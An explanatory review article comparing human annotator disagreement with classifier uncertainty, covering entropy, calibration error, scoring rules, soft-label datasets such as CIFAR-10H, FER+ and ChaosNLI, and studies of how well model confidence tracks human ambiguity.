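# Human and machine uncertainty: how far they differ, and whether people's perceptual judgements can make AI more trustworthy

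## What uncertainty means for a person and for a model

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, and most modern ones assign a probability to every category. When people sort the same pictures, a person may be unsure which category is right, or people may disagree with each other. Researchers compare human and machine uncertainty on the same items, mostly photographs and short texts, and ask whether a model would be safer to rely on if it were uncertain about the same items as people.

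Suppose that 50 people look at a small, blurred photograph of an animal. Thirty call it a cat and twenty call it a dog. The *vote distribution* for the picture, meaning the share of annotators (the people who supply labels) who chose each label, is 60% cat and 40% dog. A classifier processes the same picture and returns 98% cat, 2% dog. The crowd and the model have the same favourite answer, so a test that scores only the top answer finds no difference between them. The difference lies in how the weight spreads over the labels, and the usual measure of spread is entropy:

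H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the vote share or probability of label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the weight and highest when every label has an equal share; with two labels the maximum is 1 bit. The votes on the cat picture have an entropy of 0.97 bits, which measures *human disagreement*. The model's probabilities have an entropy of 0.14 bits, which is its *predictive entropy*. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, apply the formula to both human votes and model probabilities, then divide by the logarithm of the number of labels so that every score falls between 0 and 1. With ten labels, the cat picture would score 0.29 for the people and 0.04 for the model.

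To produce its 98%, the neural network first computes a number called a logit for each category. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add up to one. Logits of 3.9 for cat and 0 for dog give 98% and 2%. Language models use the same step to choose the next word or piece of a word. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate each option's probability from the logits of the option letters, as Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) did in *In the Eye of the Beholder*.

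How sure the network becomes depends partly on the labels in its training data. A *hard label* names one class, here "cat", often because the majority chose it. A *soft label* gives each class a probability, here 60% and 40%. Training usually lowers a penalty called cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the target and q is the network's output. With the hard label, the penalty is 0.02 for an output of 98% cat and 0.51 for an output of 60%. With the soft label, the 98% output has the larger penalty, 1.58 compared with 0.67 for the 60% output. The majority label is therefore a faithful target only where every other label has a probability of zero, as Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*.

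Researchers also estimate uncertainty from several outputs instead of one. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through a network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and takes the average and spread of the results. The experiments in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes. The method's reliability is disputed, and *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists objections, including its strong sensitivity to the dropout settings. A deep ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, each trained from different random starting values. According to the review of earlier work in *VOLTA* (2026), ensembles did much better than dropout on images unlike the training data.

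Temperature scaling adjusts an existing estimate by dividing all the logits by a single number, the temperature, which engineers fit on labelled examples kept out of training. A temperature of 2 turns the 98% into 88% and raises the entropy from 0.14 to 0.54 bits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature raises a classifier's entropy without changing the class it chooses. But the same temperature applies to every picture, so with two labels it cannot change how the model ranks pictures by confidence.

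### Calibration

Temperature scaling exists mainly to improve *calibration*, the agreement between stated probability and frequency. Of 100 answers given at 80%, a calibrated model gets 80 right. The common yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

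ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 68 are right (85%), a gap of 0.10. For the other 20, its average confidence is 60% and 11 are right (55%), a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, so confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

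A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the example got 79 of 100 answers right. If it had given each answer 79% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the 21 wrong answers. Calibration is measured over a batch of predictions, whereas an *uncertainty match*, the degree to which a model is less sure on the items where people are less sure or more divided, is measured item by item. A model can have either property without the other. ECE also requires one right answer per item, which genuinely disputed items do not have, according to a critique summarised in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026).

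Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy on a set of images in 100 categories, while a much more accurate 110-layer network was, surprisingly, far more confident than it was accurate. Their explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, after which it can lower the training penalty only by raising its confidence. Citing work by Nakkiran and colleagues, Mattei and Loureiro report that language models, by contrast, are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but then lose some of that calibration through reinforcement learning and through writing out chains of reasoning before they answer.

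### Doubt in the item, in the observer and in the group

Quite different situations can have the same entropy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 50% in both cases. A dictionary would settle the question about the word, but no ordinary source of information would help predict the coin toss. Uncertainty that lies in the item or process itself is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*.

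Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate because the distinction depends on what information could become available. If the blurred photograph is all that anyone will ever have, 60% cat may be the best possible answer and the doubt is aleatoric, but the same doubt becomes reducible if someone can get a sharper photograph. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement and separate once the learner receives a second. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes naming the resource that may change, such as the amount of data or the number of features, before calling uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic.

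Even with the resource fixed, definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. *Position* (2025) gives an example that also applies to the cat. Suppose the data rule out all but two candidate models, one certain of "cat" and the other certain of "dog". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain.

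In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, a study of everyday images, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) assume that annotators know perfectly well what cars and airplanes look like, so their disagreement comes mostly from the image. This assumption is reasonable for such objects, but the annotators' votes can't confirm it. The researchers acknowledge that the entropy of the votes measures only total uncertainty, as does the predictive entropy they calculate using dropout. A model's uncertainty may be high for a clear picture because its training data contained few like it, so equal scores for people and a model need not have the same cause.

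Votes also don't show how sure each voter was. A count of 30 to 20 for "cat" could come from 50 people who were all certain but disagreed, or from 50 people who were all guessing with a slight lean towards "cat". Measuring *human confidence*, how sure one person is of their own answer, requires a separate question.

Riedler and colleagues had five annotators judge, for each of 225 items, whether a statement followed from a caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph behind the caption. The annotators rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged about 5.4 when all five agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two. So people in divided groups were somewhat less sure, but most were far from guessing; they had read the item differently and were confident in their reading. The annotators split three to two on only 39 captions and 46 photographs,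 and all the items came from a pool that earlier annotators had marked "neutral", so the size of the drop may not carry over to other material. Confidence also differs from reliability, because, as *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) points out, an annotator can be highly confident and often wrong.

### The main datasets

Most datasets keep one label per item and discard the individual annotators' votes. Researchers who study human and machine uncertainty therefore often reuse the same few datasets that kept them.

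| Dataset | Items | People per item | Choices | Individual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs | about 50 | 10 animals and vehicles | no |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 small photographs | 3 | the same 10 | no |
| ImageNet-16H | 4,800 distorted photographs | at least 6 | 16 objects and animals | low, medium or high |
| FER+ | about 35,700 faces | up to 10 | 8 emotions | no |
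| ChaosNLI | 4,645 short texts | 100 | 2 or 3 | no |

CIFAR-10H covers the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures only 32 pixels wide. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly for that low resolution, since people make too few errors on sharp pictures to yield a useful signal. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each sorted 200 images. Every 20 trials included an obvious picture as an attention check, and the team removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgements, between 47 and 63 per image. The images vary widely in difficulty. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows a ship that annotators could easily identify, a frog that two people took for a horse or a deer, and a deer that the annotators could not make out.

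Most of the disagreement is slight, however. Singh and Pakrashi count 35.7% of the images as unanimous, and the average normalised entropy of the votes is only 0.075, where a single dissenting vote among 51 gives 0.04.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, and the team rejected only workers whose answers followed a mechanical pattern. All three agreed on 60.27% of the images. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote reduced that to 9%. These labels mix real ambiguity with carelessness more than the CIFAR-10H labels do, because the team did not check workers against known answers.

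To create ImageNet-16H, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four strengths. They had 145 people make 28,997 classifications and rate their confidence in each. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) relies on this dataset because CIFAR-10H has no confidence ratings. In a random sample of ten images, people's confidence varied widely on nearly every one.

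The FER+ task is more subjective. For *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to pick one emotion for each face. Singh and Pakrashi report that some faces have as few as three votes after annotators who failed attention checks were removed. The average normalised entropy is 0.247, more than three times that of CIFAR-10H.

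ChaosNLI is a text dataset with 100 human judgements per item, collected by Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* In most items, which test natural language inference (NLI), a person reads a short context and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In about a third of the items, the person instead chooses between two possible explanations. One NLI context describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators judged the statement correct and fifty chose "neither". Such splits are more common in ChaosNLI than in ordinary text because it includes only three-way items on which just three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

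A vote distribution reveals less when there are fewer annotators, and unanimity among a few people is weak evidence that an item is clear. If the true split on the cat picture is 60 to 40, three people picked at random will be unanimous 28% of the time, and their majority will be "dog" 35% of the time. The FER+ team found that the majority of three annotators matched the majority of all ten on only 46% of faces. This rose to about 67% with five annotators and above 80% with seven. Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 texts on which five earlier annotators had all agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, against 0.80 for the disputed texts from the same source.

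### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Uncertainty matters in practice because many AI systems are designed to handle the cases where their confidence is high and pass the rest to a human. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite work on classifiers with such a "reject option" from as early as 1970, and Guo and colleagues recommend that doctors take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. Each referral takes someone's time, so the operator sets a threshold for referral. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a closer match with human perception would reduce the burden of needless alarms.

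The threshold misses two kinds of cases. The first is a confident error, such as when the model assigns 98% probability to "cat" but the animal is a dog. The second is hidden ambiguity, where informed people would disagree but the model's output doesn't show this. Hidden ambiguity can matter in a medical or legal setting even when the model's answer is defensible, because a reviewer might have wanted another test or a second opinion.

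Singh and Pakrashi examined a threshold of 95% on the average confidence of eight image networks. It let through 84.0% of the CIFAR-10H images and 49.1% of the FER+ test faces. The networks hardly ever disagreed on those images, while the normalised entropy of the human votes averaged 0.057 for CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for FER+. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that the images people found ambiguous largely end up above the threshold. Their averages support that for CIFAR-10H, where about 64% of all the human disagreement is in images that passed. For FER+ the share is about 31%, so the threshold sent most of the disagreement about faces to review. Much of the disagreement that passed was also mild, since one dissenter among ten people is enough to produce an entropy of 0.156. But an average can include the occasional picture that splits people thirty to twenty, and no reviewer will see that picture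 if the networks' average confidence in "cat" is 98%.

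## Arguments about what a model's uncertainty should match

If people split thirty to twenty over a blurred animal and a model gives "cat" a probability of 98%, whether the model is wrong depends on what that probability refers to. It could be the chance that the animal is a cat, the share of people who would call it a cat, or how sure one particular person would be. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found that researchers in natural language processing use the same output in the first two ways. Both uses fit the usual definition of calibration, which is that events given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. The event could be that the model's answer is right or that an annotator picks the label.

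When a biopsy can confirm whether a tumour is malignant, a model's uncertainty should be tested for calibration against biopsy results. If three of five radiologists call a growth malignant, their votes are evidence about it, but the right treatment depends on what the growth actually is.

Whether an email is rude depends on how people take it, and no independent test can settle the question. If 60% of readers would find the email rude, the sender wants to know that figure. The vote distribution is therefore the right target, as long as the voters resemble the readers. Baan and colleagues warn that a pooled distribution may not represent the groups inside it. If one office finds an email polite and another finds it rude, the pooled figure might be 50%, which is wrong for both offices.

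For facial expressions, what a model's uncertainty should match depends on what the model is used for. The FER+ votes record which emotion observers see in a face, which is what a photo editor needs when looking for a cheerful-looking picture. A program for detecting distress has to detect what the person feels, and ten observers could all agree on that and still be wrong.

A model's uncertainty should match one person's doubt when the aim is to predict that person's behaviour, for example to offer a radiologist a second reading of scans they tend to hesitate over. The person's doubt can also be used as a substitute for the true outcome when nobody knows it, but then it is only as good a target as the person's calibration. Matching someone's doubt is a different aim from human-alignment, which requires only that if the person's confidence and the model's are both at least as high in one case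 as in another, the true probability is at least as high too.

What disagreement between annotators means also depends on their instructions. Baan and colleagues cite a distinction between descriptive instructions, under which annotators report their own beliefs, and prescriptive ones, under which they all apply one consistent belief. If a company asks moderators to apply a written definition of hate speech, a split between them means that someone misapplied the definition or that the definition is unclear. If it asks what they personally find hateful, a split means that their opinions differ.

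### Calibration against a majority vote

Where no independent truth is available, researchers usually treat the majority label as the right answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can then score as badly calibrated even if it reproduces people's votes exactly. For example, if 100 pictures each split people 60 to 40, the model's top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is always 60%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.40. A model that gave the same answers with 100% confidence would have an ECE of zero, although its output would show none of the disagreement.

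The problem comes from the majority vote, which treats a 60–40 split as unanimous. If one randomly chosen annotator supplied the "right" answer for each picture, the imitator would match it about 60% of the time, and its ECE would be close to zero.

As an alternative, the 2022 paper compares the model's probabilities f with the vote shares v, one item at a time, using three measures:

- The entropy error is H(f) − H(v). It is negative when the model is surer than the voters are united.
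- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the voters.
- The distribution error is ½ Σ |fᵢ − vᵢ|, known as the total variation distance. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

On the cat picture, a model that assigns 98% to "cat" has an entropy error of 0.14 − 0.97 = −0.83 bits. It ranks the labels correctly, and its distribution error is ½ (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38. A model that reversed the vote shares, with 40% "cat" and 60% "dog", would have an entropy error of zero despite favouring the other animal, but its distribution error would be 0.20. Only a distribution error of zero guarantees that the model has reproduced the votes.

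Baan and colleagues then used about 1,500 ChaosNLI texts to test RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared it with a perfect imitator that returned the share of the 100 votes each answer received.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
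| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect imitator has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but moved its predictions only slightly closer to the votes. Fewer texts had very large distribution errors, but fewer had almost none, because a single temperature makes the model less sure of clear texts as well as disputed ones. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too sure to too unsure on average. The test also favoured temperature scaling, because the team picked the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test texts themselves.

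The paper's title is broader than its argument, which is a good reason not to calibrate against a majority label when there are only votes to go by. The argument doesn't apply to the tumour, because a biopsy gives a right answer independent of the vote.

### Scoring a model on only a few votes

The distribution error has a flaw when items have far fewer votes than in ChaosNLI, as they do in most datasets. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. The distribution error meets that standard if the exact population shares are known, but not if each item has a single vote.

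Suppose 70% of a population would call a picture "cat" and 30% would call it "dog", but the dataset contains one person's vote. A model gives "cat" a probability of q. If the vote is "cat", the observed shares are 1 and 0, and the distance is ½ (|q − 1| + |1 − q|) = 1 − q. If the vote is "dog", the distance is q. The expected distance is therefore

0.7 (1 − q) + 0.3 q = 0.7 − 0.4q

This falls steadily as q rises, so a model scores best by reporting 100% "cat". A model that reported the true share, 70%, would score worse.

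Two older scores avoid the problem. The log score is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the observed label. Its expected value here is −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q), which is lowest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so at q = 0.7. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the observed result. Its expected value is 0.7 × 2(1 − q)² + 0.3 × 2q², which is also lowest at q = 0.7.

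| Probability of "cat" | Expected distribution error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% (the true share) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | infinite |

Weather forecasters know this flaw from the "naive linear score", which is minus the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. In *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) prove that a forecaster can improve this score by putting too much probability on likely outcomes and too little on unlikely ones. When each item has one vote, the distribution error equals this score plus one.

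The flaw shrinks as the number of votes grows. With two labels, the best q is the median vote share across possible samples with the same number of votes. For a true share of 70%, the median is 80% with five votes and 70% with 100 votes. For a true share of 90%, it is 100% with five votes, so a model would still do best by claiming certainty. The flaw should therefore have little effect on the results for RoBERTa, but more on those for small datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. Its organisers scored two of the datasets by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, an average of log scores that does not have the flaw.

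### New calibration measures

Several papers from 2026 adapt calibration to soft labels. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) keeps the bins of ECE but replaces the fraction of positive outcomes in each bin with the average soft label. A model that returns 60% for pictures with a 60% vote share then has an error of zero, as it should. But the measure still uses averages, so opposite mistakes can cancel out. If a model gives 60% to two pictures whose vote shares are 20% and 100%, the average share is also 60% and the error is zero, even though the model is off by 40 points on both.

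Leznik also applies the argument to a radiologist who is 70% confident that a growth is malignant, and wrongly claims that, with biopsies as the labels, ECE will be lower for a model that reports 95% than for one that correctly reports 70%. If 70 of 100 such growths prove malignant, the model that reports 70% matches the observed rate, and the one that reports 95% is off by 0.25. ECE did favour an overconfident model in Leznik's simulations, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the labels in those simulations counted every case with a probability above 50% as positive. Majority votes round split judgements in the same way, but biopsies would still label only 70 of the 100 growths malignant. Leznik's closing advice to keep ordinary ECE for observed outcomes is sounder than the example.

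The choice of target can reverse a comparison between models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one set of models on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its vote distributions. The models trained on majority labels had the better ECE (0.036 compared with 0.098). When the models were compared against the votes, those trained on vote distributions did better on every measure, including the Brier score (0.079 compared with 0.118) and the correlation between the models' entropy and the entropy of the votes (0.64 compared with 0.49).

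Kohli also varied the number of annotators behind the soft labels. Ten per text were enough for 87–95% of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's expected log score exceeds the lowest possible value. The entropy correlation, a direct measure of uncertainty match, levelled off at between 20 and 50 annotators. Learning which texts people disagree on therefore takes more annotators than learning roughly what share of people choose each label.

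*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) estimates how much choosing a temperature with majority labels worsens the Brier score. For nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the votes, then scored both against votes on held-out items. The temperature fitted to votes gave a lower (better) Brier score in all nine, by about 0.003 for photographs and by 0.045 to 0.134 for texts.

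The vote-based temperature was almost certain to have some advantage, because Dogah chose it to minimise that score. The use of majority labels may explain only part of the larger gaps for texts. In five of the six text comparisons, the vote-based temperature also had the lower ECE, which suggests that the other temperature suited these texts badly even by the majority-label standard.

### Disagreement as signal and as error

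These soft-label measures are useful only if the votes are worth matching. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. They say that when votes split 60–40, a model that reports 60% confidence in the majority label is more valuable than one that falsely claims certainty.

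Their case is convincing for politeness, one of their three examples. It is weaker for another, the small photographs of CIFAR-10H, because each shows a real animal or vehicle. A 60% vote for "cat" may fairly summarise what people can make out in the photograph, but the animal is still either a cat or not. Even for politeness, a handful of votes is a noisy estimate of what the wider population thinks. The politeness dataset averages 6.7 votes per text, which gives a 60% share a standard error of about 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 100 votes.

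An older tradition treats disagreement among annotators as error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, in which every item has one true label and annotators have their own error rates. The model estimates the labels and error rates together. A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty level for each item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that recovering a hidden true label is a different task from matching a distribution of votes.

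The two tasks can give very different answers. Suppose that each of the 50 people who saw the blurred animal had a 60% chance of naming it correctly, that their errors were independent, and that cats and dogs were equally common. Each vote for "cat" then multiplies the odds of a cat by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for "dog" divides them by 1.5. With thirty votes for "cat" and twenty for "dog", the odds of a cat are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. An error model would therefore infer a 98% probability of a cat, the same figure that looked overconfident when compared with the split in the votes.

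The weak point is the assumption that people's judgements are independent. Everyone looked at the same blurred picture, and if a shadow looks like a cat's ear, many of them will make the same mistake. Ten surplus votes are then much weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

Researchers can estimate the shares of signal and error by asking annotators to review their own answers. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI texts and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reasons for it.

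One context says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Between them they gave all three possible answers, but only "neither" was kept, because the price might be higher in other cases. The annotator who had answered "definitely incorrect" withdrew that answer, although two colleagues still found the reason for it acceptable.

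The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each different label once per text, and they kept 749 when they reviewed their own labels. So about 15% were errors by their own later judgement. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. A stricter test, which required approval from at least two of the other three annotators, left 642 labels and raised agreement to 0.69. The texts still had 1.28 labels each on average, so some of the variation was real. However, the annotators had read their colleagues' reasons before reconsidering, and some may have given up a defensible reading because the others disagreed.

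Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements to test whether the annotators shared one truth or each had their own. If hard texts cause the disagreement, approval of a label should vary mostly from text to text. If people have stable but different readings, approval should depend mostly on who wrote the label and on how well that writer and the judge understand each other. The researchers conclude that the data fit better with each annotator having their own truth.

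Their numbers look more mixed than that. Their criterion for individual truths requires the variance between writers, and between pairs of writer and judge, to be much larger than the variance between texts. They found variances of 0.02 between writers, 0.23 between pairs and 0.94 between texts. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, but that could just mean some of the four judges were stricter than others. They also acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences.

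Most of the variety in how people labelled these texts remained after review, so keeping only the majority label would discard valid readings. However, copying the raw votes would teach a model some mistakes. Votes can also correct mistakes in the original labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with soft labels did not separate this benefit from the benefit of showing the model how people disagree.

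### When a model sees more than people

When a question has a true answer, a model may have better evidence about it than the annotators do. Suppose that radiologists are evenly divided over a certain kind of scan, while a model has learned a pattern that biopsies confirm 95% of the time. If the model reports 95%, its expected log score is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits, where lower is better. If it imitates the radiologists and reports 50%, its score is 1 bit whatever the biopsy shows. A system that refers uncertain cases to radiologists would then also send them these scans, which they cannot classify reliably.

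This argument depends on a record of outcomes. Without biopsies, no one can tell whether a model that is sure where radiologists are divided is right to be sure or is overconfident. A good record may also stop applying if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. A split among the radiologists could then be a useful warning, but a model that had learned to ignore such splits would not pass it on.

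Imitating people can also make a model overconfident. People may easily recognise a rare breed of dog in a clear photograph, while a model trained on few examples is right only 60% of the time. If the model reports 60% confidence, its expected log score is 0.97 bits, where lower is better. If it matches people's certainty and reports 99% for its top answer, the score is 2.67 bits.

Baan and colleagues conclude that one distribution cannot represent both variation among people and the risk of model error, since equal probabilities could mean that people would find all the answers plausible or that the model hasn't learned enough to distinguish them. Ordinary training doesn't solve this, because it produces one distribution per item and no estimate of whether that distribution is right. They recommend using the model's probabilities to represent variation among people and estimating the risk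 of error separately, for example with an ensemble or a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

For the email, that would mean reporting that about 60% of readers would find it rude, along with how reliable such estimates have been. For the scan, where the truth matters most, it would be more useful to report a 95% chance of malignancy and note that radiologists usually disagree about scans like this one.

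## Comparisons of human and model uncertainty on the same images and texts

Researchers usually measure how well human and model uncertainty match by computing the entropy of the human votes and the model's predictive entropy for each item, then correlating the two across items. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings of the items agree. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Squaring Pearson's correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

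### Six methods on three sets of photographs

Mendes and colleagues expected model uncertainty to correlate strongly with human uncertainty. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10H and on CIFAR-10N. They also trained a 50-layer network on clear versions of the ImageNet-16H photographs and tested it on the distorted versions. They repeated the training with ten random seeds and estimated uncertainty in six ways. The baseline was ordinary training on hard labels with Monte Carlo dropout. EUAT and CALS change the training penalty to improve the uncertainty estimates, and a deep ensemble combines several networks. Isotonic regression and DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction) work on a network that is already trained. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's uncertainty estimates and the entropy of the human votes.

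| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| EUAT | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| CALS | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The correlations between human and model uncertainty were weak but statistically significant on two of the three datasets, where the paper reports p-values below 0.05. Its summary, "no significant correlation", is true only of CIFAR-10N. The strongest correlation, 0.35, accounts for only 12% of the variation. Training on soft labels raised the correlation on all three datasets.

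Apart from DEUP, the choice of method made little difference. DEUP's low figures may not be a failure, since it aims to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network hasn't learned. If people's votes mostly reflect blur and distortion in the image, as Mendes and colleagues assume, there is little reason to expect DEUP's estimates to match them.

Mendes and colleagues also split the images by difficulty. An image was easy if the people and the model both classified it correctly, medium if only the people did, and difficult if the people got it wrong. With ordinary training, the correlations on ImageNet-16H were 0.22 for easy images, 0.08 for medium and 0.29 for difficult ones. On CIFAR-10H they were 0.21, 0.03 and 0.24. The researchers found no clear pattern and concluded that difficulty does not much affect how closely human and model uncertainty match.

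But analysing each difficulty group separately removes part of the match between human and model uncertainty. People and models were both less sure on the harder images, which raises the overall correlation but not the correlations within each group. This helps explain why all three ImageNet-16H figures are below the overall 0.34. The medium group also consists entirely of the model's errors, many of them presumably confident, so a low correlation there is unsurprising.

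### Eight networks compared with groups of people

Singh and Pakrashi tested whether the result holds for more networks. They fine-tuned eight image classifiers from three families, using the standard single labels for CIFAR-10 and majority votes for FER+. The Spearman correlation between each network's predictive entropy and the entropy of the human votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy over all eight networks gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.57, only slightly higher than the best single network's.

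They also treated each network's top answer as a vote and counted how often each group was unanimous.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 3,310 (33.1%) | 815 (22.8%) |
| People divided, models unanimous | 5,044 (50.4%) | 1,195 (33.5%) |
| People unanimous, models divided | 255 (2.6%) | 186 (5.2%) |
| People and models both divided | 1,391 (13.9%) | 1,376 (38.5%) |

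Singh and Pakrashi are most worried by the second row, which they call a critical failure case because the models' agreement hides ambiguity that people see. They found the same problem with the 95% confidence threshold described earlier. On the images that passed it, the normalised entropy of the eight networks' votes averaged only 0.009 for CIFAR-10H and 0.015 for FER+, far below that of the human votes.

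However, few of the second-row answers were wrong. The models' majority answer was wrong for 8 of the 5,044 photographs (0.2%) and 103 of the 1,195 faces (8.6%). For the faces, "wrong" only means that it differed from the answer most voters gave.

It is also doubtful that half of CIFAR-10H is ambiguous. Suppose that every photograph is clear and that each rater slips 2% of the time, by misclicking or not looking properly. The chance that all 51 raters avoid a slip is 0.98⁵¹ = 0.357, so 64% of the photographs would show some disagreement, the same share that Singh and Pakrashi observed.

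At the same 2% slip rate, eight voters would be unanimous on 85% of the photographs (0.98⁸), close to the 83.5% on which the eight networks were unanimous. So the difference in the number of voters could by itself produce most of the gap between people and models on this measure. A fairer test would compare the eight networks with eight people drawn at random for each photograph.

Slips explain only part of the disagreement. If a 2% rate of slips were the only cause, the normalised entropy of the votes would average about 0.04, whereas the actual average is 0.075. Some photographs must therefore be hard to identify, but the count of 5,044 also includes many on which one or two people out of 51 made a mistake.

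Careless mistakes are a less likely explanation for the FER+ count. With ten voters per face, voters would have to slip 12% of the time to produce dissent on 72% of the faces. That rate is high for people who had passed attention checks, so most of this disagreement is probably about the expressions themselves.

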